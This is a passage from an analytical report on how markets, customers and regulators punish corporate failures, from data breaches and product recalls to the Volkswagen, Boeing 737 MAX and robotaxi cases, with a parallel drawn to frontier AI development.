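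The evidence for the health sector is much weaker. The estimated loss is 5.2%, or $1.2 billion on average, but the dollar totals imply that it comes from only about ten incidents. The published estimate is not significant even at the 10% level. Celeny and colleagues mention in a footnote that it was significant in a simpler test, which they did not publish. Under a second estimation method, the loss was about 7% for health companies that had leaked data, while other health companies had a small gain. About ten incidents are too few to establish that investors fear leaks of medical records more than other leaks, though they may well do so.

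### A loss of $309 million

In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) also studied American companies between 2012 and 2022, using 776 news reports from RepRisk, a database of corporate misconduct and other risks. They concluded that a cyber-attack costs a company $309 million on the day the news breaks.

Their percentage losses are smaller than those of Maréchal and colleagues. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day, and the average cumulative abnormal return was −0.30% over three days. These small falls were statistically significant because the sample had several times as many incidents. The standard deviation of the three-day returns was 3.8%, so the standard error of the average was 3.8% ÷ √776 = 0.136%, and the test statistic was −2.22.

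This test accounts for extra volatility because it uses the returns around the news. It does not account for correlation, though, and with 776 incidents, an average correlation of just 0.0004 would make the result insignificant. Some correlation is likely, since 584 of the reports concerned companies that had already been in the news for a cyber-attack. Both studies therefore find a small average fall, and their conclusions differ mainly because one had more incidents and used a less demanding test.

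Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali calculated the $309 million loss by multiplying the companies' average return by their average market value, $206 billion. This gives the average loss only if large and small companies lose the same percentage. If one company is worth $400 billion and loses nothing, while another is worth $12 billion and loses 0.3%, their average value is $206 billion and their average return is −0.15%, so the same calculation gives an average loss of $309 million. Their actual losses are zero and $36 million, an average of $18 million.

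Their own results suggest this is roughly what happened. When widely read media reported an attack, smaller companies lost 0.79% over three days, while larger ones lost only 0.06%, indistinguishable from zero. So the typical loss in dollars must be far below the headline figure.

First attacks accounted for most of the average fall. The 192 companies attacked for the first time lost 0.79%, while those attacked again lost an insignificant 0.14%. Investors may have learned from the first attack that a company was vulnerable and marked down its shares. However, Akyildirim and colleagues studied 1,716 events worldwide from the same database and found the largest falls at companies with repeated incidents, so the pattern evidently depends on the sample and the method.

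### How long the loss lasts

*Long-term market implications of data breaches, not* (Lange and Burger, 2017) compared breached companies with indices of their own industries for up to six months. In the first three days the companies did 1.13% worse than their peers. By the fourteenth day they were 0.05% ahead, and on average stayed ahead. Akyildirim and colleagues likewise found that prices fell 0.25% on the day after an event and recovered in about two weeks.

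A reliable rebound would be surprising, because traders could profit by buying shares a few days after every breach, and their buying would make the rebound disappear. The apparent rebound may partly be an artefact of the measurement window. Maréchal and colleagues also found that the CAR was back near zero five days after an incident, but only because the shares had risen in the days before it. After the initial fall, prices stopped falling but did not rebound. Measuring returns against industry indices also hides any loss that a breach inflicts on the whole industry.

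Other researchers have found lasting damage. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found that breached companies' shares did 3.5% worse over the following year, that banks lost deposits and that other companies lost sales. The evidence on deposits and sales is more persuasive than the evidence on share prices. If 100 companies' abnormal returns each have a daily standard deviation of 2%, their average abnormal return over a year has a standard deviation of about 3.2%, so a loss of 3.5% is hard to tell from no loss.

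Managers may respond for longer than investors do. Tosun compared 58 companies that were hacked for the first time between 2004 and 2019 with similar companies in the same industry. The hacked companies' shares fell significantly only on the day after the announcement. But over the next five years, these companies changed their research spending, dividends and chief executives' pay relative to the others, while their performance did not change significantly.

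Tosun attributes these changes to reputational damage. They could also reflect the cost of repairs, or a new chief executive with different plans. With at least six outcomes measured over five years, one or two significant differences would be likely by chance. Still, a board that reorganises a company after a hack seems to regard it as more than a brief problem.

Customers' reactions to a breach seem to fade within months. In *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (2026), Sabherwal describes a comparison between Facebook users whose data had gone to Cambridge Analytica and users whose data had not. The victims at first trusted Facebook less and were less willing to keep using it, but within six months the difference had mostly disappeared. Sabherwal attributes this mainly to habit and the difficulty of leaving, and cautions that it does not necessarily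 mean the victims trusted Facebook again. The comparison would not detect a loss of trust that affected both groups equally, so users in general may have trusted Facebook less than before the scandal, though few seem to have acted on it.

### The effect of GDPR

The cost of a breach also depends on the law. In *Regulating data*, the source of the earlier estimate of what GDPR cost American companies, Motoki and Pinto (2025) also studied 62 data breaches. After GDPR became enforceable, companies covered by it lost up to 5.3% more of their share price than other companies did over the five days around a breach announcement, according to UEA. Motoki and Pinto believe investors were anticipating fines and lawsuits.

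Fines alone can't explain an extra fall of 5.3%. For a large company, the maximum fine under GDPR is 4% of annual revenue. If the company is worth twice its annual revenue, that is only 2% of its market value, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) points out that many European judges award little for GDPR violations, so compensation in Europe is unlikely to make up the difference. Investors may also have expected lawsuits in America, or costly orders to change how a company uses data.

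The estimate may also be too high, though the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. It is the largest of several estimates and comes from a small sample. The companies outside GDPR's reach were in health care, banking and insurance, where strict data rules already applied. Anything else that changed investors' view of breaches in these industries after 2018 would distort the comparison.

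If GDPR did raise the cost of a breach, then damage to reputation alone had cost companies less before the law. But GDPR can also work through reputation, by forcing companies to disclose breaches that customers would never have heard about. Disclosure laws without large fines seem to have had a different effect. Ford and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Goel and Shawky, which found that American share prices reacted less to breaches after states began requiring companies to notify the people affected, possibly because companies then had to announce many minor breaches too.

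Breaches at companies covered by GDPR fell by about ten a year in total, mainly because hackers and malware got through less often. A few months before GDPR took effect, the security writer Bruce Schneier had called for regulation based on Lange and Burger's results. "The market isn't going to fix this," he wrote in *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* (Schneier, 2018). His claim is too strong if the losses in sales and deposits are real, but the GDPR evidence supports the view that legal penalties add a good deal to any pressure from customers and investors.

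### Better security before a breach

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that investors reacted worse to breaches at companies with better privacy policies. They divided companies by a commercial rating of those policies, and share prices in the upper half fell about 1.5 percentage points more over three days. They suggest that investors feel betrayed when a company with a good record fails, whereas the share price of a company with weak policies already reflects the risk.

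The gap of 1.5 points is suspiciously large, given that the average fall across all the companies was only 0.3%. If the two halves were otherwise alike, the better-rated half would have lost about 1.05% and the other half would have gained about 0.45% from being attacked. More likely, the two groups differed in ways the analysis did not capture. The rating also measures policies and initiatives, which may be a poor guide to how well a company's defences work.

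Kamiya and colleagues, whose findings Akyildirim and colleagues summarise, found that shareholders lost less when the board had paid attention to risk management before the attack. Both results can be true. A published privacy policy mainly raises expectations, while an attentive board gives investors some reason to think the company will handle the attack well and prevent the next one.

A company's response to a breach may also matter. NTU's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026) describes a study of 485 American breaches between 2005 and 2018. Companies that disclosed a breach quickly, and whose security improvements then got favourable press coverage, had lower firm-specific risk over the next six months. Firm-specific risk is the part of a share's volatility that market movements do not explain, so lower risk does not necessarily mean a more valuable share. Well-run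 companies probably both disclose faster and have steadier shares, so it is unclear how much the disclosure itself reduced risk.

The main financial benefit of good security is probably having fewer breaches, and for most companies that benefit is modest. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and a breach would take 0.8% off its value. The expected loss is $8 million a year, so precautions that halved the risk would be worth $4 million a year to its shareholders. Direct costs are usually small as well. Romanosky (2016), cited by Maréchal and colleagues, studied more than 12,000 incidents and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, about what a typical company spent on computer security in a year. Many companies that spend little on security may therefore be making a sensible choice for their shareholders, though not for the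 people whose data they hold.

Careful companies could also profit if customers left a breached competitor for them, but the share prices of the breached company's rivals give little sign of this. Kamiya and colleagues found that a successful attack also lowered the share prices of other companies in the same industry, presumably because investors concluded that those companies were vulnerable too or would have to spend more on security. A rival with visibly stronger defences might still gain, but an industry average would not show it.

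## Product recalls, air crashes and the Volkswagen emissions scandal

Failures by carmakers, drug companies and airlines make it easier to separate harm to a company's customers from harm to everyone else than data breaches or privacy fines do.

### Recalls of drugs and cars

A company that recalls a product has to collect it and then repair, replace or destroy it. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, compared these direct costs with the fall in market value after American recalls of drugs and cars. Shareholders lost far more than the direct costs, about twelve times as much on one estimate. Some of the difference must come from lost trust, but some also comes from the lawsuits that investors expect injured patients to bring.

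Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls, corrected problems in the original data, and found little evidence that the recalls had cost shareholders anything. Car recalls are hard to assess with an event study because a large carmaker announces them so often that the days around one recall may include another. Many also concern a minor part that a dealer can replace in an hour, and the cost of such a repair is too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in a large company's share price. Drug recalls are rarer and can end the sales of a profitable product.

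Later evidence covers many more industries. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 recalls that American agencies announced between 1990 and 2014, and found a statistically significant average loss around the announcement. The effect varied by industry, so the dispute over cars does not necessarily cast doubt on the findings for other industries.

Even if recalls reduce a company's value on average, that may do little to make managers careful. Suppose the average loss is 1%, and the abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%. The shares will then do better than expected in about 37% of recalls, and a manager who has been through two or three may reasonably conclude that investors don't care. A manager who saves money on testing may also have moved to another company by the time the defect appears.

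### Customers can leave, bystanders can't

Suppose a chemical company sells an industrial solvent. If a bad batch ruins its customers' machines, some will buy from a competitor next time and the rest will want a discount. If the factory instead leaks solvent into a river, the people downstream may lose their drinking water, but they have no orders to cancel. The company's customers still get the same solvent at the same price. Investors have to allow for the fine and the clean-up but have little reason to expect lower sales. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is in much the same position as the people downstream.

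Pollution cases fit this account. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Shareholders also lost more when the penalty was larger, as we would expect if investors were mostly estimating the penalty. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Fines were recorded for only 148 of them, so the comparison rests on fewer than a third of the cases, and those may not be typical.

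The finding held up when it was retested, unlike the one on car recalls. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original period and got the same result. In more recent data the abnormal losses were smaller, and the average reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent. There is no sign that public concern about the environment raised the penalty over these decades.

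The British financial cases allow a more direct comparison, because the same regulators punished both kinds of misconduct under the same procedure. Armour and colleagues also recorded what each company had to pay, shown here as an average percentage of market value:

| | Harm to customers or investors | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day CAR | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Average fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
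| Average compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change in value after adding back the payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The fines can't explain the difference, since they were larger for third-party harm. Another possible explanation is that firms lost the profits from the forbidden practice. Armour and colleagues tested this by comparing offences that had clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertisements, with offences that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. Investors did not react significantly more to the profitable offences. With only 25 cases, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but the result favours lost trust as the explanation.

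Armour and colleagues suggest that, if the small gain after third-party harm is not due to chance, investors may have been relieved to learn that the company had not cheated its customers.

In an article for VoxEU, they argued that regulators should set much higher penalties for third-party harm, because nothing else makes the company pay for it. By their figures, the average fine for third-party harm would be £19 million for a company worth £10 billion, while misconduct against customers or investors would cost its shareholders about £262 million. The fine would have to be roughly 14 times as large to match that loss.

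Some customers refuse to buy from a company that has harmed bystanders, and staff may leave over it. But the evidence from pollution suggests that these reactions have usually been too weak to show up in the share price.

### Rivals after an air crash

An airline's passengers are its customers, and they can usually book with another airline. A crash should therefore send business to competitors, unless it makes people afraid to fly at all. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to estimate the two effects separately. They measured how far each of the other airlines competed in the same markets as the one that had crashed, and related this overlap to the abnormal return on the other airline's shares:

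rival's abnormal return = c + k × overlap

The number c is the expected return of an airline that shares no markets with the one that crashed. Such an airline can't pick up the other's passengers, so a negative c suggests the crash hurt the whole industry. The number k measures how much a rival benefits from being a close competitor. Suppose c is −0.5% and k is 2%. An airline with an overlap of 0.1 then loses 0.3%, while one with an overlap of 0.6 gains 0.7%. At an overlap of 0.25, the two effects cancel out.

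Bosch and colleagues found evidence that a crash helps the airline's close competitors and hurts more distant ones. Some other researchers have concluded that a crash hurts the airline involved but doesn't affect the rest of the industry. The two findings are compatible, because the competitors' gains and losses could average out to nearly zero.

*Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that an airline's shares fell further after a crash when more people died. Rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. A likely reason is that a widely reported disaster frightens people away from flying, while a minor crash makes them avoid only the airline involved. However, the number of deaths is a poor measure of carelessness, because the same maintenance error can kill two people or two hundred, depending on the size of the aircraft.

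Research on recalls is similarly divided. Jarrell and Peltzman found that competitors lost value when a company recalled a drug or a car, whereas competitors made short-term gains in the larger sample of 1,460 recalls. Whether rivals gain or lose probably depends on what people learn from the failure. Patients can switch brands if one factory has contaminated a batch of medicine, but if the active ingredient turns out to be dangerous, every company that sells it suffers. Rivals can also lose value because of how governments respond, as Alphabet apparently did when its shares fell along with Facebook's in March 2018.

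A rival gains most when the failure seems specific to one company, the rival's product is a close substitute, and the rival can supply the extra customers. The whole industry tends to lose when customers or regulators blame something all the companies share.

### German cars after Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The pollution harmed people who breathed it, most of whom had never bought a Volkswagen, but the company had also deceived its customers, who had paid for clean cars and now owned cars that needed repairs and were harder to sell.

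Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days, or roughly €25 billion. Fines, compensation, repairs and buying back cars eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. Subtracting these costs from the two-day fall in value leaves no reputational loss, but this estimate is unreliable because the shares kept falling for days and investors had little idea at first how large the costs would be. Worldwide, the group still sold a record 10.3 million or so vehicles in 2016, more than Toyota.

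The scandal also hurt other German carmakers in the United States, although the accusation was not against them. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that American buyers valued these companies' cars at $2,057 less on average after the scandal, and that annual sales were 34.6% lower as a result. They compared the change in the German companies' sales with the change at other carmakers over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences, to exclude the effects of anything that changed sales across the whole market. They also used a statistical model of how buyers choose among cars with different prices and features to estimate how much cheaper a German car would have to be to attract as many buyers as before.

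The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. BMW's American sales fell by only about a tenth in 2016, and Mercedes-Benz's hardly changed. The 34.6% is therefore a fall from the sales the companies would have made without the damage to their reputation, which nobody could observe. Some Volkswagen customers must have switched to BMW or Mercedes-Benz and made up part of the loss. The estimate also implies that buyers are very sensitive to price. On a $50,000 car, $2,057 is about 4%, so each 1% off the car's perceived value would have cut the companies' sales by more than 8%. That is a large effect, though buyers of expensive cars do have many similar models to choose from.

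The buyers' suspicion may have been fair. In 2020 Daimler, which then made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions tests. Buyers in 2015 couldn't inspect the software, so the country of manufacture was one of the few clues they had. A German carmaker that hadn't cheated had no easy way to prove it.

A shared reputation also weakens each company's reason to protect it. Suppose a scandal would cost the company responsible $10 billion and its rivals another $5 billion. A company that considers only its own profit will weigh the cost of precautions against the $10 billion and ignore the rest. Rivals that are confident of passing stricter inspections have a reason to press for them across the industry, including for themselves.

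### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash, and in the United States the grounding lasted 20 months.

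Investors reacted very differently to the two crashes. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% on the day of the first, when fears of a trade war with China were also hurting American exporters. They soon recovered and closed at a record high on 1 March 2019. Many investors seem to have blamed the accident on bad luck or the airline. Nine days later, the second crash made a fault in the aircraft seem much more likely, and the shares lost 11% of their value, about $27 billion, in two trading days.

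By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines and higher production costs. Subtracting that from the two-day fall in its market value would leave less than $9 billion as reputational loss. But few people in March 2019 expected the grounding to last 20 months. If investors expected it to cost $5 billion, then $22 billion of the fall reflected other fears, such as lost orders. Later share prices can't separate reputational loss from the direct costs either, because the pandemic stopped most air travel in the spring of 2020 and airlines everywhere put off buying aircraft.

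Boeing delivered 806 commercial aircraft in 2018, slightly more than the 800 from Airbus, its only large competitor. In 2019 Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863. Boeing was recovering when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The American regulator then limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build.

Airbus still delivers more aircraft than Boeing. It delivered 793 in 2025, according to APA's *Airbus vor hektischem Endspurt* (2026), and is aiming for a record 870 in 2026. By the end of October 2026 it had delivered 621, as *Airbus muss bis Jahresende noch rund 250 Jets ausliefern* reports. Boeing had delivered 524, about 6% more than a year earlier, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026).

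Airlines and leasing companies are nevertheless buying many Boeing aircraft. Boeing received 165 new orders and no cancellations in October 2026, its best October since 1997. Of these orders, 150 were for the 737 MAX, including 140 from the leasing company Avolon. Avolon makes money only if airlines want to rent its aircraft for many years, so it must expect passengers and pilots to accept the MAX. Boeing was not far behind Airbus, which took 202 orders that month.

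Boeing's finances look much worse than its order book. For the third quarter of 2026, Boeing reported a record $745 billion in unfilled orders, including more than 6,300 commercial aircraft, but a net loss of $116 million on revenue of $24.2 billion. Its commercial aircraft division had an operating loss of $697 million, according to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026). Boeing also paid about $0.7 billion that quarter under a settlement with the US Department of Justice.

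Boeing owed $45.9 billion at the end of September, up from about $14 billion at the end of 2018. At 5% interest, the additional $32 billion costs $1.6 billion a year. The pandemic and other troubled aircraft programmes account for a good part of that borrowing. But before the pandemic, Boeing's best-selling aircraft was already grounded and the company already faced a large bill from its customers.

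### Two suppliers and a ten-year queue

At the pace of the first ten months of 2026, Boeing would take ten years to build the aircraft it has already sold. Airbus also has years of orders to fill, and an airline that cancels with Boeing goes to the back of the Airbus queue. Suppose an airline is due to receive a Boeing jet next year, and Airbus could deliver a comparable one in six years. If the new jet would save the airline $2 million a year in fuel and maintenance, waiting the extra five years costs $10 million. The airline will switch only if it thinks choosing Boeing would cost it more than that in lost passengers or further groundings. If it flies only Boeings now, it would also have to retrain its pilots and mechanics to switch.

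Airbus could not have taken over much of Boeing's business in any case. To meet its 2026 target, it had to deliver 160 aircraft in December, more than in any previous month, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). If customers had moved a tenth of Boeing's current orders to Airbus, it would have had to build about 630 more aircraft, almost nine months of its planned output. American car buyers who had doubts about German cars in 2015, by contrast, could switch immediately to another make, such as Lexus.

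Airlines that can't switch to another supplier can still claim compensation for late aircraft and ask for a lower price on their next order. Neither reduces the number of aircraft on order, so a count of orders understates what a failure costs the manufacturer. Boeing also obtained American approval for the smallest version of the 737 MAX only in the third quarter of 2026, and for the largest in October. Both approvals came years later than planned. In the meantime, Airbus could sell its A321neo to airlines that wanted a larger single-aisle jet.

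The 737 MAX crashes probably cost Boeing well over $20 billion, including legal settlements and lost sales. But most of the documented cost came from regulators grounding the aircraft and from contracts that entitled airlines to compensation. Without the grounding, airlines would have had little claim against Boeing and few other aircraft to buy. After the first crash, regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying, and Boeing's shares reached a record high within about four months.

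## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Regulators did much of the damage to Boeing by grounding the 737 MAX. They had similar power over the companies racing to build driverless taxis, at least in states that require a permit for them. This race is also the closest earlier parallel to the one in frontier AI. Several companies spent billions of dollars on an unproven AI technology that each hoped to bring to market first, and it could kill pedestrians who had never agreed to the risk.

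### A death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the $150 permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, so Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed the company. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona officials had collected no safety information from self-driving companies. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents, mostly minor, between September 2016 and March 2018.

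On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such accidents but can't punish anyone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains what went wrong. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, and its own system left emergency braking to the operator, who was looking at her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

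The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber stopped testing everywhere, settled with the woman's family within two weeks and resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and the investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. Four months later Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, for shares, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora.

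The unit therefore lost over $3 billion of its value between the two deals. The pandemic is a better explanation for this than the crash, which investors already knew about in 2019. The pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides and made an expensive research project hard to justify. The crash did stop Uber's testing for nine months, though, which may have left it further behind its rivals.

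### Cruise's three weeks

General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was already operating in Phoenix and Austin and was preparing to open in many more cities. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet.

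On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise had not caused the first collision and perhaps could not have avoided the second, but it handled the aftermath badly. Its staff intended to show regulators the full video. Fortune (2024) reports that in some meetings a poor connection prevented this, and nobody from Cruise said that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired by Cruise and GM to investigate, did not find that staff had meant to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted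 to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were not safe enough and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in other states too, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its staff. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis.

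### What Cruise lost, and through whom

Cruise's fines were small relative to its losses. The company offered the utilities commission a settlement in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024) and eventually paid it $112,500. It also paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and a criminal fine of $500,000. Cruise lost about $3.5 billion in 2023, and at that rate the three fines together equalled between five and six hours of losses. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

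Riders had little chance to punish Cruise. The public did not learn that the car had dragged the woman until the day California suspended the permits, and after that Cruise was no longer offering driverless rides. Even losing every rider would have added only about 3% to Cruise's losses, because its revenue was about $100 million a year.

GM's withdrawal did the most damage. GM said the business would need much more time and money and that the market was becoming more competitive. It might have withdrawn even without the accident. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, although it had had no comparable scandal, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. But the accident made GM's decision much easier, because Cruise spent most of the following year rebuilding while Waymo kept adding riders.

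Cruise's clearest reputational loss was among officials. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits partly because it no longer believed what Cruise told it, and the collision alone might have led to a smaller penalty. GM based its decision mostly on a financial forecast, which the suspension had made worse. Share prices can't be used to measure how much investors blamed Cruise, because GM published its quarterly results on the day of the suspension.

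### Permits that a regulator can withdraw

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive without a human and from the utilities commission to charge passengers. Either can stop the business, which greatly increases the cost of an accident. Take a company that earns $150 million a year in one state and has a 10% chance each year of a serious accident costing $10 million in fines and compensation. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. If the state would also suspend the permit for a year after half of such accidents, the average cost of an accident is

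10 + 0.5 × 150 = 85

or $85 million, and the expected loss rises to $8.5 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk is now worth $4.25 million a year to shareholders instead of $500,000, even if no customer cares about safety.

Cruise had no profit to lose when the suspension came, but the delay was expensive because the company was spending billions of dollars a year trying to reach the market first.

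Permits don't reliably show in advance which companies are careful, though. The utilities commission gave Cruise permission to expand less than eight weeks before the accident. Regulators also depend on companies to report what happened, which is one reason they treat concealment so severely. And a company can start where the rules are lighter, as Uber did in Arizona. When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, Texas required no state permit, and AI developers need no comparable permit to release a model.

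### How safe Waymo's cars are

In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. The company publishes its crash data, and other organisations have compared its record with that of human drivers.

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used liability insurance claims, which people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. They compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human-driver benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The TechSpot article *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving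 Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, which cover 271 million miles.

| Study | Driverless miles | Measure | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 9 | 78 expected | 88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 2 | 26 expected | 92% |
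| Insurance Institute | about 50 million | Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with injuries | about 185 | about 1,025 expected | 82% |

Waymo gave the last result as 841 fewer crashes, an 82% reduction, which implies the two totals in the table.

The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. However, Waymo had only two injury claims, which is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

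The evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers is strong. Waymo took part in the study, which calls for some caution, but outsiders file insurance claims, so the company can't easily leave out an unfavorable one. The Insurance Institute's independent study found a smaller reduction, though it counted different events over different miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin is an exception.

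Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the difference is even larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Most of these people are not Waymo's customers and will never know that a human driver might have hit them.

### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026. The following month it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Herger (2026) notes in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* that customers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber. Uber was once a rival but gave up its own driverless cars.

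Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to official state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, its lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. This rate is much higher than the Insurance Institute's because it counts any contact, however slight.

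In November NHTSA began examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six, although Waymo says it has received no school-bus ticket since March.

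Waymo also issued two recalls that month covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hale (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the cars are staying off freeways for now (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

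Tesla's service is newer and smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026 Tesla started commercial rides there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The fleet has about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

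*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened on driverless taxi trips at about 8 km/h or less, and the two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver on board. Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than the miles driven. Eight crashes are too few for a fair comparison with Waymo.

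### Why Waymo is ahead

Waymo's lead is the best evidence from this industry that safety pays, but there are several other explanations for it.

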